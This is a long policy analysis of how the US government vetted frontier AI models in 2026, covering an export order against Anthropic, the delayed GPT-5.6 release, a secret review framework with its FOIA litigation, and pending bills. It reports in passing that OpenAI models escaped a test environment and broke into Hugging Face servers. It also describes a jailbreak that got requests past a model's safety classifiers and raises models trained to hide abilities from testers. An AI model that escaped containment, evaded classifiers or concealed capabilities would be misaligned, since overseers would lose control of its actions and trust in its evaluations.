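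Anthropic also had some evidence for a First Amendment retaliation claim. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order online as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act, so this claim would have been harder to prove than the one Judge Lin was then considering.

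Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and officials had told it they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their concerns. A lawsuit might not have been faster, since Lin had taken 17 days to block the Pentagon's measures after Anthropic sued in March.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. It argued, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that Anthropic had cut off access only under threat of enforcement.

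Legion dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). It might have been able to continue under *FBI v. Fikre*, the No Fly List ruling, because Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. But Legion had little reason to pay for a test case once it had the product back.

### Two accounts of the same day

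Officials say they issued the order only after Anthropic refused to cooperate. Sacks wrote that they told Amodei about the jailbreak and asked him to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

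Anthropic's side says it heard only of a "national security threat" on the 1 p.m. call, with no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government gave the company only verbal evidence. The accounts overlap more than they first appear to. Amodei spent part of Friday arguing that the bypass was narrow, so he evidently learned which one officials meant. The letter also came almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. But nobody has claimed that the government gave Anthropic a written case to answer before acting.

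In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk from foreign military intelligence but didn't say which military use he feared or how Fable made it more likely. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order included Mythos 5 even though Amazon had jailbroken only Fable. But the report relied on a single unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. If officials did suspect this, they could have told the company in confidence and asked it to look for the intruder.

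The two sides also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. In its first statement, Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

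Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders need AI to answer. About 80 security executives and experts argued similarly in an open letter, warning that the order took good tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

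Sacks, by contrast, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. An administration official told Axios that no rival's model had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could reproduce Amazon's results, because someone who gets past Fable's safeguards might reach abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks and that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous for the public.

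That was a reasonable fear, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer it. Anthropic's better reply is that Amazon's technique didn't unlock those abilities. As a safety margin, Fable's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic says the technique only got requests within that margin past them. CAISI's favourable opinion of the old safeguards supports this, if Anthropic has reported it correctly. The government has published no evidence for the claim about a weapon.

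Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes a choice between restricting a model only when it lets an adversary do something new and restricting any model with a dangerous ability. He thinks critics underrate the second approach, because an ability can't be taken back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. That approach would also cover nearly every frontier model.

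Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. The public still doesn't know what evaluation, if any, the government completed between Thursday night and Friday afternoon.

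Commerce is not reported to have sent a similar letter to any of Anthropic's rivals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to controls applied "selectively on a disfavored firm" (R Street Institute). Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution. Later events fit caution better, because officials negotiated from the first weekend and let the models return within three weeks. Still, the order had no end date when Lutnick signed it, and there was no published test that Anthropic could pass to have it lifted. On June 18, the four House members asked what the criteria for lifting it were and who would decide.

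### OpenAI agrees to wait

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff on June 24 that he thought agreeing was the quickest way to a wide release.

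The limited preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Other accounts gave officials a larger role. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes about 20 government-approved organisations, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the administration was to approve customers case by case. A company that was refused access therefore wouldn't know whether OpenAI or the government had turned it down.

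The request had some basis. By OpenAI's figures, its flagship version, Sol, matched an earlier release of Mythos on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. In trials against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and parts of an attack but didn't build a complete attack on its own. The preview also covered Terra, a cheaper version that OpenAI said performed about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI also reported better hacking results for Terra, so there may have been a reason to hold it back, but neither the company nor the government gave one.

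OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that general release would follow on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

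| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Record | Three letters, quoted by journalists or lawyers | OpenAI's announcement and news reports |
| Reasons given | Risk from foreign military intelligence, without details | General security concerns |
| Legal basis cited | 2018 export control law and its regulations | None |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
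| How it ended | A letter with conditions | Clearance by the White House |
| Possible court challenge | Constitutional claims, or plain excess of statutory power | Only if OpenAI could show that officials had coerced it |

The informal request did less damage than the export order because OpenAI had time to plan, no customer lost a product it was already using, and nobody had to sort users by nationality. It is better for officials to raise doubts about a model before its launch than to recall it afterwards. Officials also treated the two leading developers more equally than Anthropic's critics and supporters might have expected on June 12, although OpenAI never faced a threat of prosecution.

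But the order gave outsiders much more to examine. Lawyers could check Lutnick's citations against the regulations and find that they didn't match, members of Congress could ask about particular clauses, and Legion could challenge the order in court. A company left off OpenAI's list had no such document to examine or challenge.

The request also came two weeks after the export order, so it is hard to call OpenAI's agreement entirely voluntary. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in Trump's executive order.

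## The unpublished testing framework, August to December 2026

Officials were still writing the framework that Kessler wanted companies to follow when he gave that warning in July. They finished it at the end of the month. On August 3 an unnamed White House official confirmed to reporters that it was complete but wouldn't say what was in it. The official said that even if documents were unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, is suing to have the framework released and quotes the remark in its *Complaint* (2026).

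### What the framework reportedly contains

The government has confirmed very little about the document in writing. It is seven pages long, bears the date July 31, 2026 and has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The rest comes from journalists' unnamed sources, many of whom had heard about the White House's meetings with companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

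- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
- The government can review a model for 30 days before release. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product.
- During the review, employees have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
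- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models, whose weights anyone can download, once a developer has released them.

This definition doesn't quite match Trump's June order, which tied covered status to a classified test of hacking ability and put the NSA's director in charge of the threshold. "A risk to national security" could also include help with biological weapons. The sources may not have mentioned the test, or officials may have widened the scheme. One source told Axios that the definition more or less relies on developers knowing when they are making a frontier model. OpenAI probably does know, but a company slightly behind the leaders may not.

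The limit on employees' access may be the most useful provision. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff, and notes that critics had called companies' internal use of unreleased models a blind spot in earlier proposals. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents to the public.

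### Who has read it

Officials sent some companies a draft and received their edits. On August 4 they presented the final text at the White House but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies now depend largely on memory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reportedly attended the meetings that day. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but the government has published no list of participants.

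Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that nobody outside the process knew which trusted partners would get models early, or whether they could include foreign governments. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

Developers of open models avoid the review, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left these developers out of the preview. The exemption for open models also covers the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, though a voluntary scheme would hardly have reached them anyway. Hoefer told Axios that officials were negotiating any limits on Chinese models separately. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump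 Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials might add open models to the framework later.

### The records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless one of nine exemptions applies. On August 7 Protect Democracy asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of its participants. It asked them to hurry because new models kept coming out. The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", and none of the four had released any records by September 1, when the group sued.

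Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics had signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework.

In mid-September the science office released a first batch of 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records.

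On October 30 the cyber office answered for all four agencies and refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this came despite an agreement with the group in September. The office did supply a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, so that the requester and a judge can test the claims. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the 30 records, which total 60 pages:

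| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The records themselves are not available, but the government's index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The messages begin the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, which supports press accounts that officials were approving OpenAI's customers and not just hearing about them.

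The government cites only the draft order as a record of the scheme's legal authority. The draft dates from three days after Trump called off the first signing ceremony and two months before officials finished the framework. Other offices may have later legal advice, but the four agencies the group sued have not listed any.

### What a judge can test

**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. But in August the White House official was apparently talking about an unclassified document, and Trump's order classifies only the hacking test. An agency may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs this for each document. A judge can ask who classified the framework and when, and whether the company employees who read it had clearances. Judges can also read the records in private. They usually accept an agency's explanation of the harm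 from disclosure if it is plausible, so the government could still win on this ground.

**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute requires the government to withhold. The cyber office relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as the details of a flaw or a way to block an attack. This looks like the weakest of the four claims, because officials wrote the framework themselves and a list of approved customers doesn't describe a threat. Courts sometimes reject broad readings of secrecy statutes. In one case, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Judge Beryl Howell refused to let the CIA withhold information merely because its staff might use it in their work.

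**Exemption 4** covers confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The cyber office says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable claim for the lists themselves, since companies often keep their customers private. But the messages also record which organisations the government cleared, and those clearances are the government's own decisions.

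**Exemption 5** protects internal advice, including communications with the President and with government lawyers. It fits the draft order well but the finished framework badly, because the Supreme Court has held since 1975 that agencies can't use the privilege for internal deliberations to hide the rules they apply. The government has also shown the framework to companies. The privilege for presidential communications is broader, but in 2013 a judge in the same court refused to apply it to an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had circulated widely among agencies.

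Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release the rest of the record unless it is "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt material, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado put it in another case. The cyber office says it can't separate out anything releasable in the 60 pages. That is hard to believe of a seven-page framework that reportedly includes a statement reassuring developers of open models. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims by early December.

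### GOLD EAGLE and the use of software flaws

Protect Democracy also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered in June. The index lists no record of them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the White House launched the Treasury-led clearinghouse on July 14, with open-source software providers among the participants. Participation is voluntary, but the law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), found it unclear what obligations participants would have.

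A clearinghouse of this kind is needed. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that AI was exposing old security problems more than creating new ones, as Starks (2026) reported in *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, someone has to decide which to repair first. But GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* points out that the clearinghouse will work only if companies trust it enough to report what they find.

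The 2015 information-sharing law also shields companies from lawsuits when they share threat data. It was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend it only until December 11.

The NSA's role in the clearinghouse gives companies a reason to be cautious about reporting software flaws to it. *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists the agency's director among the clearinghouse's members. The NSA also uses software flaws to break into foreign computers. Repairing a flaw can take weeks, and many users install the repair late or never. In the meantime, the NSA could exploit the flaw that a company had reported for repair.

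The 2015 law limits how the government can use information that companies share under it. The permitted purposes are mainly defending computers and investigating certain crimes, and they don't include spying on foreign networks. But the limit doesn't cover flaws that officials find themselves, for instance by running a developer's unreleased model during the 30-day review.

For those, the government has the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its 2017 charter sets out these steps:

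1. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies, which have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw.
3. A board weighs the danger of leaving the flaw open against its value for intelligence, policing and military operations. Its members include the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the CIA.
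4. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that disagrees can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the board favours disclosure, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

The board has no members from outside the government, and agreements with foreign or private partners can keep a flaw out of the process. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed, but a single undisclosed flaw can do great damage. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, with an attack tool called EternalBlue. Someone then stole and published the tool, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many users hadn't installed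 it.

The government reported disclosing 39 flaws through the process in 2023. A board that discusses flaws one at a time can handle dozens a year, but probably not the thousands that AI models may find. Officials will need quicker rules for most cases. A default of repair would reduce the conflict of interest more than a default of waiting for the board.

### Is this licensing?

Writing for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argued that the export order, the limits on GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's later clearance together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In his view, the export order now acts as an implicit threat to every developer, so officials don't need to repeat it. He also compared the scheme with Biden's order, which Trump had denounced as a burden on innovation but which required much less of developers.

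The libertarian Cato Institute usually disagrees with Conner's organisation about regulation, but the two agreed on this point. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it worse than formal licensing in some ways. A drug regulator, by contrast, must judge specific risks on technical grounds, explain its decisions and allow appeals, under powers that Congress has defined. Londoño still opposed regulating AI like medicine. He wrote in mid-July, before officials had finished the framework, so his evidence came from the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI.

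According to Conner, several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information about the framework. Representative Lori Trahan told Fortune that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

The administration replies that the scheme is voluntary. Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, the framework has "voluntary" in its title, and no published rule penalises a developer that stays out. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that on October 1 Cairncross warned against government overregulation and called for closer collaboration with industry. The framework also has not kept every dangerous model off the market. By early September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest level of hacking risk.

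A better test is what would happen to a developer that refused, but none is known to have refused since August. A source told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, participation could become "de facto mandatory", because a company that declined would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. After what happened to Anthropic, "de facto licensing" seems a fair description for the few large developers of closed models, though the best evidence for it predates the framework. The description doesn't fit developers of open models, because the framework doesn't apply to them.

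### Secrets worth keeping

The best example so far supporting the government's case for secrecy came on December 5, 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

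A company can often repair a software flaw within days, but replacing an algorithm means updating countless devices and services. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves don't expect to finish switching to the newer standards until the first half of 2027. If they had published their methods, criminals and foreign spies could have started work on attacks before most organisations had begun to switch. Even naming the algorithms would have shown people with capable AI models where to look. A developer may also not tell officials about such a discovery unless it trusts them not to leak it.

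Officials can make similar arguments for keeping parts of the framework secret. The hacking test would be useful to adversaries, and a developer that knew its exact contents could train a model to hide its abilities. Details of where officials keep unreleased models would help someone steal them. A list of trusted partners would show attackers whose systems to break into. Officials reportedly suspected in June that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

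The NSA seems to have put defence first in this case. On December 2 it publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to the new standards. It could also gain from reading the messages of foreign governments that are slower to switch, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing so.

But the companies disclosed a good deal. They told the public that the weaknesses existed, which standards were still safe and when they planned to switch, and kept back only what would help an attacker. The dispute over the framework is about where to draw a similar line:

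| Information | Protect Democracy's position | Government's position | Security reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test and threshold | Doesn't ask for them | Classified | Strong |
| Details of unrepaired flaws | Doesn't ask for them | Shares them to get repairs made | Strong until users install repairs |
| Criteria and procedures in the framework | Publish | Withhold | Weak, except for details of how officials guard models |
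| Names of trusted partners | Publish | Withhold | Moderate |
| Legal basis | Publish | Withhold as internal advice | None claimed in the index |

Whether to publish the partners' names is the hardest question, because publishing them could help attackers and hiding them could conceal favouritism. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners doesn't carry the same security risk, because telling a hospital how to apply for early access would reveal nothing about how to break into a network.

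The government has previously published the rules for a security process while keeping some of its details secret. In November 2017, during Trump's first term, the White House published the charter for handling software flaws, which named the agencies on the board and the factors they must weigh. The flaws and a classified annex stayed secret.

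## Proposals for constraining AI vetting, 2026

Congress could order the White House to publish its AI framework, much as the first Trump administration published its charter for handling software flaws. But officials could rewrite the framework a week later, because it has no basis in statute. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted four bills that would give the government explicit but conditional power to stop a model, but none had passed.

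### Four bills and a company's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, about three weeks after Lutnick withdrew the export order against Anthropic. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three more sponsors, two of them Republicans, and shows the bill in committee. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Private "independent verification organizations" licensed by Commerce would routinely check the largest developers.

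Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a narrower bill the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large AI systems keep a working way to shut those systems down. After a serious incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to use it.

The two newest proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff, another California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing system that would require approval before release and in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan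 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. That bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Its main terms include overriding some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

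| Proposal | Who tests | Who may stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | A new regulator in Commerce | The model lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
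| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody beforehand | Homeland Security Secretary | A serious incident has happened |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | The government | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. That is probably true, but it would be true of almost any statute with a threshold, because Commerce can now send an is-informed letter on very little evidence. The disagreement is therefore about how high the threshold should be.

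Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. They also report that Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but hasn't formally joined the bill.

### Criteria and deadlines

The two July bills specify how an emergency order would work, so they are easy to compare with the export law that Lutnick used in June.

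| | Export law | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce, through BIS | Commerce Secretary, after consulting an under secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA's director, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Standard | Unacceptable risk that an item reaches foreign military intelligence | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | An incident such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage |
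| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable on new findings | None |
| Appeal | Constitutional claims, or plain excess of statutory power | Hearing inside Commerce, then a federal district court once the order is final | Reconsideration by the same Secretary; the D.C. Circuit |
| Disclosure | None for a private letter | Congress within 3 days; Commerce publishes final orders, with redactions | Report to Congress, with no deadline; company notifies users |
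| Privacy | No terms | Public assessment reports may leave out personal information | No limit on what officials do with user data |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order must identify the model, describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state the conditions for lifting the order and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Lutnick's letter did none of this. The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users, uses or missing safeguards, so the choice would not be only between doing nothing and shutting a model down for everyone.

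Security agencies can work to deadlines, as the foreign investment committee has for decades. When the committee needs more time, however, companies sometimes withdraw a filing and resubmit it, which restarts the review period.

The FRONTIER Act's standard requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it might not cover a model that helped a thousand criminals steal $5 million each by hacking, even though the thefts would total $5 billion.

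The clause meant to stop officials from going around the Act has a larger weakness. It makes emergency orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But Lutnick cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would get the model, and a future Secretary could do the same. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Congress could close the gap by making the clause cover every security-based restriction on a model's release, whatever officials call it.

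Neither July bill does much for users' privacy. Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Homeland Security Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the product's terms of service. A user might learn of a suspension order, but only the company could appeal it. Lawmakers could easily amend any of these bills to limit the government's access to stored conversations and require the deletion of what testers don't need.

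### Separating the testers from the people who restrict

At present the NSA's director helps to set the classified threshold for hacking ability and then judges which models exceed it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposes two changes to the June order:

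- The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's testing standards. The agencies would still make the final decision.
- NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

The first change would help with errors, because these centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But many of them depend on Pentagon contracts, so they may be more willing to tell the NSA that a test is badly designed than to say that the agency is keeping a model to itself. The second change would be cheap and could happen without Congress.

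Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would judge whether a very large developer manages its risks adequately. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who alone could issue an order. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers would adapt faster than a federal regulator. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, supported this division of responsibility because it uses the industry's specialists and leaves Commerce to license the verifiers and step in only when a danger is imminent.

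The arrangement would also give a developer a written opinion from someone outside both the company and the government, which the developer lacked in June. But verifiers might go easy on developers to win their business. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators so long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. The July FRONTIER text requires verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, would report on whether they are.

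Formal separation also needs a strong civilian body to work in practice. Congress put NIST in charge of civilian computer security in 1987, and within two years NIST had agreed to hold back new techniques whenever the NSA disagreed. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a similar worry about the proposed under secretary for AI security, which the July text creates in its list of definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary and could overrule any advice.

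Without waiting for a statute, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Courts and secret evidence

A court can test the government's reasons only if it can act in time and hear from someone who has seen the evidence. In the TikTok case, Justice Gorsuch invited Congress to consider the second condition. The outside advocates who appear before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already provide a partial model.

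Another model comes from a 2011 ruling by the Ninth Circuit appeals court. It held that the Treasury should have considered giving Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, an unclassified summary of secret evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read it. The court still upheld the charity's designation because it thought neither step would have changed the result. Such disclosure is easier to arrange for AI developers than for most people the government accuses, since Anthropic already holds a Top Secret facility clearance and the other leading companies also sell to the military.

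The main limitation, as British experience shows, is that cleared lawyers who have read the secret material generally can't discuss it with the person they are arguing for. That person may be the only one able to explain an innocent phone call. Britain has used such lawyers, called "special advocates", in closed hearings since 1997. In 2009 its highest court ruled that suspects under house restrictions must be told enough of the case against them to give their lawyers real instructions. With an AI model, the problem would be technical, because a lawyer who can't show an exploit to the company's engineers would struggle to say whether it works.

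On paper, the FRONTIER Act gives developers surprisingly good access to the evidence behind an order. At a hearing within the Commerce Department, the Secretary must give the developer "all information" he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The text makes no exception for classified material, though officials would surely ask for one before the bill passed.

Its court provisions are much weaker. No judge could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, which might take 45 days. The only exception is for claims that the Act, or the Secretary's structure or authority under it, violates the Constitution. A company alleging retaliation would be challenging an order, not the Act, so it might have to wait. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after officials announced them, and a law meant to restrain officials shouldn't make a court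 slower than that. Lieu's bill lets a company go to the D.C. Circuit at once but sets no deadline for the judges.

### Auditors, a board and Congress

Congress could require the inspectors general of Commerce and the Pentagon to audit AI vetting every year, as it once ordered the audit that uncovered the FBI's exigent letters. Neither July bill requires such audits for emergency orders. Auditors could check whether officials kept to the 30-day review, who was and wasn't made a trusted partner, and whether the NSA used models borrowed for testing for any other purpose.

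The law lets the Defense and Treasury secretaries stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security, if they explain why to Congress. Since the Treasury and the NSA both help run the June scheme, the secretaries could block much of the audit. The President can also fire the inspector general. A statutory audit would still be worth having, because Congress could notice if a report were missing.

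An independent board could review the whole system instead of one department's part in it. Congress could widen PCLOB's remit beyond counterterrorism, but the board can't vote, and after *Slaughter* it is unclear whether its members are protected from dismissal. The GAO may be better suited to the job. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the President can't fire him. The GAO can't issue orders to agencies, but a reviewer doesn't need that power. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits, so the statute would have to grant it access explicitly.

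Reports to Congress work best when lawmakers' objections to them have consequences. The FRONTIER Act would require that four congressional committees receive every emergency order within three days and a summary twice a year. None of the four is an intelligence committee, so the members who know most about the NSA might not see a classified annex about the NSA's tests.

An expiry date gives such reports more force. The approaching deadline for Section 702 helped produce the 2024 limits on FBI searches, but when the law lapsed in 2026, a safeguard for Americans abroad ended too. If Congress sets an expiry date for a power to block models, it should make the notice, audit and appeal provisions permanent.

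### People who report from inside

Audits and hearings depend on someone knowing what to ask for. In an AI review, the people most likely to notice misuse are a developer's engineers and the agency staff who work beside them.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* records that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, included protection for employees who report problems. Trahan's office summarised this protection as a separate subtitle. The FRONTIER Act has no such section. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025 would protect AI company employees who report security flaws or violations, but it mainly addresses misconduct by companies.

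Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to Congress's intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld from the committees a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had judged it urgent. Congress learned of the complaint only because Atkinson risked his job by telling the committees it existed, and Trump fired him in 2020.

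A law on AI vetting could let both groups take classified concerns directly to cleared committee staff and sue over reprisals. These protections wouldn't cover someone who leaked an unrepaired flaw to a newspaper, and probably shouldn't.

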